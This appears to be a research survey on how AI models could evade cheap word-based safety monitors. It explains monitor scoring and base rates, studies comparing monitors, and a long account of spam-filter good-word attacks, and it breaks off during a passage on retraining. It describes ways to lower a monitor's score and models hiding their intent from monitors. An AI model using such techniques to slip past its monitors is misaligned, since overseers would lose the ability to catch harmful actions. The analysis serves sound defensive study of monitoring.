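# How easily capable AI models could evade cheap text-based safety monitors

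## What is a text-feature monitor, and what counts as evading it?

A text-feature monitor is a small program that measures simple properties of an AI model's writing and flags the text if the measurements add up to a high enough score. These properties are called features, and examples include whether a given word occurs, how long the text is, and how often some phrase appears. The AI models are language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which produce text and increasingly act through it by running commands and calling other software. Text-feature monitors have the same design as the statistical spam filters of the late 1990s, and much of what researchers know about how these monitors fail comes from spam filtering and malware detection.

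Developers monitor their models because training does not guarantee good behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should detect. Other monitors look for misuse, where the harm starts with a user or with an instruction somebody planted in an email the model will read.

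### From words to a score

The crudest monitors give every word or phrase they look for the same weight. *DialogGuard* (2025), an evaluation of chatbot replies on sensitive personal subjects, used one as a baseline. It had a list of words and phrases for each type of harm, including "if you really loved me", and classified any reply containing a listed entry as harmful. One innocent use of a listed phrase is enough to trigger such a rule.

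The usual improvement is to give each feature a weight and add the weights up. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that word. The score is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the monitor flags the text when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Words with positive weights raise suspicion and words with negative weights lower it.

Two methods of finding the weights were popular in spam filtering, and Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), point out that both end in this same formula. Naive Bayes begins from counts. It takes the odds that an item is bad before anyone reads it, and multiplies them by one ratio for each feature:

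P(bad | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(bad) / P(harmless)] × ∏ᵢ [P(xᵢ | bad) / P(xᵢ | harmless)]

The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another, which is plainly false of real language. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A word that occurs in 2% of bad items and 0.5% of harmless ones contributes the logarithm of 4, about +1.4. A word with those frequencies reversed contributes about −1.4, and the two cancel, which is what a spammer exploits in a good-word attack by adding words typical of harmless messages. (Absent words contribute small terms as well, but these fold into the weights and the threshold, as do the starting odds, so the form stays the same.)

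Logistic regression, the other method, starts by assuming that the log odds are a weighted sum. It then fits all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. If two words always appear together, naive Bayes gives each of them full weight, while logistic regression splits the weight between them. Lowd and Meek trained both kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using just under 290,000 features. When both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail, logistic regression let through 31% less spam.

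The learned weights are often not the ones a person would have picked. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a logistic regression on language models' outputs to detect successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Of the 50 phrases that counted most towards "harmful", none named a harm, and about a third were ordinary instructional phrases such as "start by" and "here are". "Unfortunately" and "therefore" lowered the score. One polite refusal scored as harmful because it then offered a list of resources. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computed log-odds weights for words in model responses and found almost no overlap between the resulting vocabulary and a hand-written list made for a similar purpose. A good part of what these monitors measure is therefore the style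 that happened to accompany harm in the training data, and style is the part of a text that a writer can most easily change.

### Why developers want cheap monitors

The more thorough option is to have one capable model read another's work, which is now typical according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Smaller judges cost less. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) gives prices between $0.10 and $2.00 per thousand judgments, or $100,000 to $2 million a day for a billion daily outputs, and a typical delay of 0.4 seconds for the fastest models run locally.

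A weighted sum of words takes very little compute by comparison. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that a word-based logistic regression trained in seconds on an ordinary processor and came within about four percentage points of a neural classifier on familiar data. A developer can run a monitor like this on every output without a noticeable delay, and use the slower monitor only on the outputs it flags.

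*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind at Anthropic. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic, and in one version about a tenth of it goes on to a second stage that uses more computation. The final system used over 40 times less computation than a single compute-heavy classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Its first stage computes a linear score from the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes, so it is not a text-feature monitor. Google DeepMind's deployed monitor also reads activations. A developer who cannot or does not want to access a model's internals can use text features instead.

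### Error rates and rare events

The detection rate is the share of bad items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging raises both rates. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested a monitor that is triggered by risky words in a conversation. Thresholds that caught about half of the unsafe conversations also flagged a large fraction of the harmless ones. Tightening the threshold until the false positive rate was 4.9% reduced the detection rate to 18.1%.

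The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a logistic regression on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxic language but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a method that used model activations reached 0.97. Sentiment depends on sarcasm and on which words a "not" applies to, and adding up scores for words and word pairs captures little of either.

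A respectable AUROC can still go with flags that are nearly all wrong, because bad outputs are rare. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is bad, the detection rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%. Out of a million outputs, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, or 0.9%. In general, with p for the share of items that are bad, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

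P(bad | flag) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

and when p is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny too. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. With two intrusions hidden in a million log records a day, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also drew on studies of power stations and factories, which suggested that operators stop believing an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

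Luo and Gowda's monitor shows the same effect on a language model's output. On one well-behaved model, where about 2% of outputs were harmful, the monitor's AUROC was 0.67, but on average across thresholds only about 5% of its flags were correct. The 5% figure is rough because the test set held only four harmful outputs.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by their detection rate with false positives capped at 10%, because misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks. That cap may be tolerable for a first-stage screen, but if 1 output in 10,000 is bad and the monitor detects 90% of bad outputs, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. A developer who wants people to read the flags directly has to set the threshold much higher, which makes evasion easier because an evader doesn't have to lower an output's suspicion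 score as far for it to pass.

### Changing the text and changing the numbers

Evasion means changing an item so that the monitor no longer flags it while the item still does what its author wants. Monitors also miss plenty of harmful text that nobody has disguised, but this isn't evasion. In one of their settings, Luo and Gowda found any of the instructional phrases they looked for in only 3 of 16 harmful outputs. A model that stops giving dangerous instructions under pressure hasn't evaded the monitor either, because its score falls as a result of doing what the developer wanted.

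Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) make the definition precise for malware in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A function φ turns a real object z, such as a phone app, into a list of numbers φ(z). In much of the theoretical literature, the attacker alters these numbers directly, by finding a change δ such that the classifier accepts φ(z) + δ. A real attacker has to change the app itself, with a transformation T such that the classifier accepts φ(T(z)), and there may be no working app whose features equal φ(z) + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of a real attack: the attacker must be able to make the changes, the app must still do what it did before, the result must look plausible to a person, and simple clean-up such as deleting unused code must not undo the attack.

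The two kinds of attack can differ greatly. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019), Tong, Li and colleagues give the example of a malicious PDF. Adding an object to the file makes it larger, so a calculation that adds an object while shrinking the file may describe a file that nobody could build. The size of the change in the features is also a poor guide to whether the malware will still work. An attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, which changes the features a lot but leaves the malware working, whereas deleting a single script tag may break it.

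The gap is probably smaller for word features, since a writer can add almost any word and replace most others. But it is harder to check that the text has kept its function. Malware either runs in a test environment or doesn't, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved function as passing a set of automated tests. With a reworded explanation, somebody has to judge how much it still teaches its reader. An experiment that measures only the monitor's score will therefore count some ruined texts as successful evasions. The usefulness that an evader has to give up is part of the camouflage cost, which a defender wants to be high.

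### Where the pressure comes from

Adaptive pressure is any process, deliberate or not, that favours outputs the monitor does not flag. Its four main sources differ mostly in how much information about the monitor reaches the text.

In what Lowd and Meek call a passive attack, the spammer has no contact with the filter and guesses which words are likely to occur in ordinary mail. A spammer with query access can do better by sending test messages, seeing which ones the filter blocks, and working out which words help. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) class both as exploratory attacks, which leave the classifier unchanged, rather than attacks that corrupt its training data. They report that the known tricks of real spammers were mostly exploratory.

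Training can create pressure to evade a monitor without anyone designing the evasion. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. If a low monitor score is part of the reward, training will strengthen whatever lowers the score, which might be better behaviour or the same behaviour in different words. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content in a model's written reasoning creates pressure to hide bad intentions rather than to change what the model does. Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists possible causes, including the leakage of a model's reasoning into the material that graders score and the fact that one model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer. A team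 that tries several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags creates a similar but weaker pressure, even if nobody trained the model on the monitor's score.

The last source of evasion is the model's own choice. In strategic evasion, a model expects a monitor to read its output and writes to avoid detection, without having been trained to do so. Davies and Bearman list this separately from the obfuscation that reinforcement learning produces. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a model are weakening.

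### How far a language model resembles a spammer

Most of the detailed evidence on evasion concerns spammers and malware writers. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, because a monitor of AI output computes the same kind of sum as a spam filter and the evader only needs to score below the threshold, but the circumstances of the two cases are less similar.

Every message a spammer sends is meant to make money, so the spammer always has a motive to evade the filter. A model trained against a monitor's score can learn to evade the monitor without a motive, because the training procedure searches for outputs that do so. A model that evades by choice needs a motive, and it presumably has none for the great majority of its outputs. This is another reason to expect a low base rate of deliberate evasion.

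Spammers also get many attempts and lose almost nothing when a message is blocked. A deployed model may get only one attempt at a serious action, because a single flag would bring in a human investigator. During training, though, a model produces an enormous number of outputs and loses as little as a spammer does when one fails.

Spammers, deployed models and training processes also differ in how much feedback they get. Lowd and Meek note that active attacks require user-level access to the filter, which a spammer can sometimes get by opening an account with the same email provider. A deployed model usually learns nothing about its score, unless the monitor blocks an action and the model can see the block. A training process that uses the score gets the number itself, which is far more informative than a yes or no. Because spammers fall between the other two on both attempts and feedback,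 results from spam are likely to overstate what a deployed model can do and understate what training can do.

The evidence from spam is probably most out of date on fluency. Spammers wrote "vi@gra" to hide a word from the filter, or pasted a block of unrelated words under the advertisement. People easily notice these edits, and a filter can learn the odd spelling as a new feature with a strong weight. A current language model can rewrite the whole passage in another register, with correct spelling and no text that looks pasted in.

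## How well do cheap monitors of language models work when nothing is evading them?

Even when nobody is trying to evade them, cheap monitors do well on data that resembles their training data and much less well on other data. Most recent studies compare text-feature monitors with two alternatives, probes and judges. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of word counts. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so reusing them takes almost no extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out. A judge is a language model that reads the text and gives a verdict. Some judges are large general-purpose models prompted for the task, and others are guard models, which developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

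### Probes and judges

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with judges on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The team's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and also missed 8.6%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for the judge, but it flagged 7% of harmless questions about security, compared with the judge's 14%.

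Some cheaper monitors missed most of the attacks inside very long inputs. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of them. The team had trained it only on short inputs, and averaging dilutes the score of a brief harmful passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller judge, missed 55%.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report that their best probe for monitoring agents slightly outperformed the strongest judge that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. They told agents to complete a hidden task alongside the user's task in 14 simulated scenarios, and each monitor had to distinguish the steps before the agent began the hidden task from those after. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. After each of the agent's steps, they added a question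 such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for a "yes" with its score for a "no". The probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the judge reached 0.977.

The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen agent, the best probe's detection rate for hidden-task steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of the judge Kimi K3. Commercial judges from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than Kimi K3, but only because their providers blocked many of the requests, so a strong judge can probably do better than these results suggest.

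### When written reasoning misleads

A model's written reasoning can mislead a text monitor without anyone intending it. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests from three benchmarks to open models that reason at length before answering. Each monitor predicted from the reasoning whether the answer would be a safe refusal or harmful. The models often wrote in their reasoning that a request was illegal, then answered it anyway.

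The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe) and recall R (the share of safe answers that were predicted to be safe) as 2PR/(P + R). On a model with 7 billion parameters, a linear probe scored between 69 and 74 out of 100 on the three benchmarks. GPT-4.1-nano, used as a judge, scored 51 to 55, and the fine-tuned text classifiers scored between 32 and 65. Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. The students who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't seen any, and interviews suggested that the first group had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

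A monitor's F1 score depends on its threshold, and the study does not compare monitors at a fixed false positive rate. A text classifier equalled or beat the activation probe on two of the five models when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, so the probe's advantage is less general than the F1 scores suggest. The models had lost some of their safety training when their developers fine-tuned them on mathematics and science, so their reasoning may match their answers less well than a commercial model's would.

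### Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate

Chan and colleagues' probe measures at the end of the reasoning, when the model may already have settled on an answer, so it could be detecting the coming refusal more than any judgment of harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested for this difference in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026), using 15 models and 38 ways of reading their activations.

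Mishra and colleagues treated the model's own refusal as a detector. On a difficult test set of 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong label, the typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. The table gives median results for the difficult set. The embedding classifier is a logistic regression on a list of numbers that a small separate model produces to represent a text's meaning.

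| Detector | AUROC on familiar requests | AUROC on difficult requests | Detection rate at the model's own false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embedding classifier | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 1.00 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |

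All the monitors looked nearly perfect on familiar requests. On the difficult ones, the linear probe did no better than watching whether the model refused, and about as well as the embedding classifier, which has no access to the model. A monitor that took its measurements just before the reply detected 44%, but its score followed each model's decision to refuse, so it is of little use for requests that the model is fully willing to answer. Part of its lead was also an artefact of identifying refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 replies checked that this search had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

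Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. Their monitors predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer, and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations. The researchers then had the same model reread the transcript in a different format and trained new monitors on the activations from that rereading, which lowered AUROC by at most 0.014. Most of the information these monitors use is therefore in the text, although extracting it may take a capable model.

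Large judges also sometimes miss evidence in the text. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), a model was given a secret wish to do harm and an instruction to act helpfully. The best judge, GPT-4.1, separated the model's answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing. A statistical test reached 0.94 by using a model without assistant training to compare how probable the answers were under each intention.

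A monitor with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false positive rates that rare events require. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use activations and found that they had a mean AUROC of 0.962 but a detection rate of only 41.6% under a tight limit on false positives. At a target false positive rate of 5%, 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs caught under 20% of the jailbreaks in at least one large family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family.

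### Shortcut learning

The same monitor design can score much higher on one benchmark than on another. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reached an F1 of 99% on one set of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others. A common cause of such differences is shortcut learning, in which a classifier learns a feature that correlates with the label in its training data, such as topic, format or tone, instead of what the label stands for.

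Shortcuts often come from how developers collect training data. They tend to get harmless responses to harmful prompts from models that refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, are labelled "harmless". Training on this data doesn't teach a classifier to distinguish the wording of a refusal from the absence of harm.

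Training data sometimes doesn't determine what a classifier learns to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a lie detector fitted on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the one the task calls for. A probe for truth and a probe for the answer the task calls for fit this data equally well. They give different results only when the task calls for a lie, which is when the detector is needed.

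Length and layout are also common shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a logistic regression using six surface features of answers in truthfulness tests reached an AUROC of 0.973 on one benchmark of invented answers, which were much longer than the accurate ones. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), four formatting features alone reached 0.94 or more on some benchmarks for detecting machine-written text. Probes that seem to show whether a model knows it is being tested may also be responding to the prompt's format, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which examined one model.

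A monitor's verdict may not even depend on the rule it is supposed to enforce. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that check cases against written regulations. On familiar data, their own probe had an AUROC of 0.952, a general judge with 8 billion parameters had 0.901, and four guard models ranged from 0.735 to 0.908. In one example, a rule required a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400 days. A guard model correctly flagged the case, but it also did so after the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. Some guard models never receive the rule. One that did could identify the right clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, but it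 is slower and costs more.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four guard models and three activation monitors, each set to a false positive rate of 1%. All seven flagged bluntly worded requests more often than milder versions of the same requests. Models also tend to refuse blunt requests, so a good part of a monitor's measured detection rate may come from requests that would have done no harm.

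### Two ways to find a shortcut

One way to check a monitor is to train a word-count classifier on the same examples and compare their scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, a logistic regression on word counts, weighted so that words found in most texts count less (TF-IDF). The study also tested classifiers that used short sequences of characters, or only the length of the prompt.

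If word counts do as well as the monitor on a benchmark, it takes a different test to show whether the monitor measures anything deeper. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts without access to the rule reached AUROCs of roughly 0.90 to 0.98 on four of seven public compliance benchmarks. *ObserverBench* (2026) dropped a test of whether monitors could tell unsafe help from harmless discussion of the same security topics, because word counts did as well on it as the activation monitor.

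The other check is to test on data from a different source. A random split of one dataset leaves the same shortcuts in both halves, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which such splits inflated the AUROC by several points compared with leaving out a whole dataset. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a probe to ten datasets at a time and tested it on the eleventh. Its mean AUROC was 0.728, down from 0.849 when they fitted it to the same dataset they tested it on. Word counts also averaged 0.728, but the probe did much better on regulatory cases (0.783 to 0.523) and much worse on legal questions (0.549 to 0.865). Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. A threshold carried over from other domains produced false positive rates as high as 77% to 94%.

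Researchers can also remove one suspected shortcut at a time. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word-count classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the training set lacked the test set's distinctive keywords. Probes have the same weakness. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words, but failed on unfamiliar data.

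*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) tested word-count classifiers on Werewolf, a party game in which some players must lie about their role. The classifiers appeared to identify deceptive players, but in a control with no deception to detect, they separated two honest roles just as well. Classifiers fitted to one model's utterances were right 95.9% of the time on those same utterances and 52.7% on other models' utterances. Scoring a classifier on its own training text inflates the first figure, but the second is still poor.

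### Why a high score says little about robustness

A test set estimates the detection rate on texts as their authors happened to write them. An evader can choose among many versions of a text. Let A(x) be the set of versions of a harmful text x that still do what its author wants, including x itself. If the evader can find the version with the lowest score, the detection rate that remains is

P(the lowest score s(x′) among all x′ in A(x) exceeds t | x is bad)

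This rate is never higher than the ordinary detection rate and can be far lower. An ordinary test set contains x but not the alternatives in A(x), so we can't use it to estimate the difference.

Suppose two monitors each flag 95 of 100 harmful texts. With monitor A, each flagged text scores 0.5 above the threshold and contains an unnecessary phrase that adds 1.4 to its score, so removing that phrase brings all 95 below the threshold. Monitor B puts its weight on words that the instructions need, so it still flags all 95 after unnecessary phrases are removed. The two monitors have the same detection rate on the unedited test set, and they could have the same AUROC.

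A shortcut can stay accurate for years if nobody has a reason to break its link to the harm. Accuracy on new data is a good sign, but that data still comes from people and models that weren't taking the monitor into account. When Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's candidate responses, the share that passed an automatic check rose by 5.2 percentage points, but an attack that adapted to the probe erased the gain. Kramár and colleagues report that the techniques that made their probes more accurate did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

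## How did spammers get past word-based filters?

A spammer can get past a word-based filter with a good-word attack, which adds innocent words to the advertisement. Early attempts mostly failed because spammers added the wrong words. Researchers then found ways to identify the right words, and showed that a spammer who could test messages against the filter needed very few of them.

### From misspellings to added text

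The first spam filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of a collection of spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of other mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham got better results by counting how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages, and using the counts to calculate a spam probability for each word. One of the best indicators of spam was "ff0000", the web code for bright red. On Graham's own mail, this filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams and flagged no legitimate messages.

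Spammers responded by disguising the words that filters had learned. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that this made spam easier to catch. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because the correct spelling sometimes appeared in his legitimate mail but the misspelling almost never did. A new misspelling can still get through until the filter has seen it, and Virus Bulletin's *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* points out that there are endless ways to misspell a word.

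Other spammers kept the suspicious words and added harmless text to outweigh them. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) lists spams that opened with a page of ordinary-looking correspondence, a copied news story or a block of random dictionary words. In *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004), a developer of the SpamBayes filter said that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random words, whereas until shortly before he had seen only one or two such messages a week. Some spammers hid the extra words from readers by printing them in white on a white background.

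Spammers could copy text that filters associated with legitimate mail, but this sometimes stopped working quickly. The company Habeas owned the copyright to a short poem and licensed it to senders who promised to follow its code of conduct, so the poem was a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers copied it anyway. In one stream of mail that Yerazunis describes, the poem became a strong sign of spam in less than a week.

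In *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004), John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, analysed 28 million spams that the security company Sophos had collected at decoy addresses between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used at least one trick to get past filters, but the share with none was rising. He thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot.

### A good-word attack with four words

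Suppose a filter has a threshold of 2 and gives weights to four words: "mortgage" (+2.5), "refinance" (+1.5), "meeting" (−1.2) and "thanks" (−1.0). Every other word has a weight of zero. A spammer wants to send an advertisement that contains the first two words.

| Weighted words in the message | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage, refinance | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 | Yes |
| mortgage, refinance, meeting | 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Yes |
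| mortgage, refinance, meeting, thanks | 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 | No |

The advertisement hasn't changed, and anyone who opens the message can still read it. Writing "meeting" twice wouldn't help, because this filter only records whether a word occurs. The spammer needs several different good words and has to know or guess which words have negative weights.

### Guessing which words are good

Adding random words to spam is a poor way to get it past a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when random words were added to a short spam message, the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages.

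Lowd and Meek measured how much better a spammer could do. They tested the same naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 10,000 newer messages, which a different group of Hotmail users had received in early May 2004. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of legitimate mail. This rate is high, but some of the apparent false positives were spam that users had labelled as legitimate. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to beat.

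To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a spammer's list have an average weight of w̄, which is negative for good words, the number the spammer needs is

k = 1 / |w̄|

The results for guessed words come from this calculation, not from running altered messages through the filters.

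Random dictionary words had a positive average weight in both filters, so adding them made a message look more like spam. About 132 of them would have doubled the median spam's margin above the naive Bayes threshold. The average was positive because most email was already spam and many spammers were padding their messages with random words, which made a random dictionary word more typical of spam than of legitimate mail.

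Adding common English words to a message lowered its spam score only slightly, since spam contains them too. Spammers needed between 845 and 2,110 of these words to get half of the blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better. A spammer can find them without seeing anyone's private mail, by dividing each word's frequency in a public collection of text by its frequency in a public archive of spam. With the best lists, 112 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 were enough for logistic regression.

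The spammer would still have to pick the right collection for the filter. With the list from Reuters news articles, the spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against logistic regression. With the list from online discussion groups, the spammer needed 149 words against logistic regression and 257 against naive Bayes, the most of any of the four lists against that filter.

Other filters responded differently to the same words. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) added words to one short spam, making 1,000 versions for each number of words they tested. SpamBayes, which can label a message legitimate, spam or unsure, accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common English words added. With 100 random dictionary words, it accepted none but was unsure about 978. With 400 random words, it accepted 858. Random words may have worked because the filter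 had learned from a different collection of spam. A second filter, CRM114, which also uses sequences of words, caught every version, and common words tended to raise its score.

Wittel and Wu's test probably overstates how vulnerable SpamBayes was. They used a single spam message with very few header lines, which record details such as the sender and route. Graham-Cumming notes that most filters of this kind rely heavily on headers.

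### Testing words against the filter

A spammer who can see which messages get through a filter can learn which words defeat it. Graham-Cumming sent a single user 10,000 spams with random words added. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when somebody opens the message. Graham-Cumming then trained a second filter on the words in the messages that got through, and found a small set of words that would reliably get a spam past the first filter.

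Many of these words were personal to the recipient. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* suggests that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" worked because Graham-Cumming had perhaps attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. Such words are hard to guess, and a list that works on one person's filter may be useless on another's. This is why Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter. A provider that uses one filter for everybody loses this protection, because a spammer can use the words found in one search against all its users.

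Lowd and Meek tested filters of this shared kind. They started with one legitimate message and one spam. They removed words from the legitimate message and added words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter classified the message as spam. The resulting message scored barely above the spam threshold, so adding almost any good word would make the filter accept it. They then added each word from a dictionary in turn and recorded which ones changed the filter's classification.

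This search produced a list of good words but didn't show which were best. A longer version also added a suspicious word to the borderline message and checked which good words could outweigh it. Repeating this with different suspicious words could separate strong good words from weak ones. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

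| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression was a more accurate filter than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was much easier to beat with test messages. It had more words with very large weights, although the average negative weight was about the same in both filters (−0.023 for logistic regression and −0.024 for naive Bayes). Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, enough to move the median blocked spam 63% of the way to the threshold. The strongest in naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13, so the median spam would have needed at least eight good words to get through.

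A spammer who is guessing will probably miss the few strong words, but one who can test words will find them. Lowd and Meek tried to correct this by training a new logistic regression with smaller weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but this filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further might have helped but made the filter less accurate on ordinary email.

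Sending 60,000 test messages is worthwhile only if the filter protects enough mail. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million spams delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. They also considered a filter that deliberately misclassifies some messages. A spammer could get around this by repeating each test and averaging the results, and the filter would make more mistakes on everybody else's mail. Graham-Cumming proposed giving the sender no feedback, for example by blocking remote images.

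But a spammer can also run the search on a substitute filter and hope the words work on the real one. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using filters they had built from two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. They found 11 good words by attacking a simple word-based filter for the energy company Enron's email. Several, such as "enrononline", were specific to the company.

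Without an attack, the language-model filters missed between 1% and 4% of spam. Adding the 11 words after the first sentence raised this to between 27% and 38%, and adding them at the beginning raised it to 100%. Adding them at the end made little difference. The filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message, so words at the beginning probably pushed most of the advertisement past that limit. The 100% figure is therefore poor evidence about language-model filters that read the whole message.

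### Retraining on the attack

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They split their test messages into two halves of 5,000. They added random words to each blocked spam, one at a time, until the message got through or they had added 100. The words came from lists of 1,000 good words, taken from both versions of their search.

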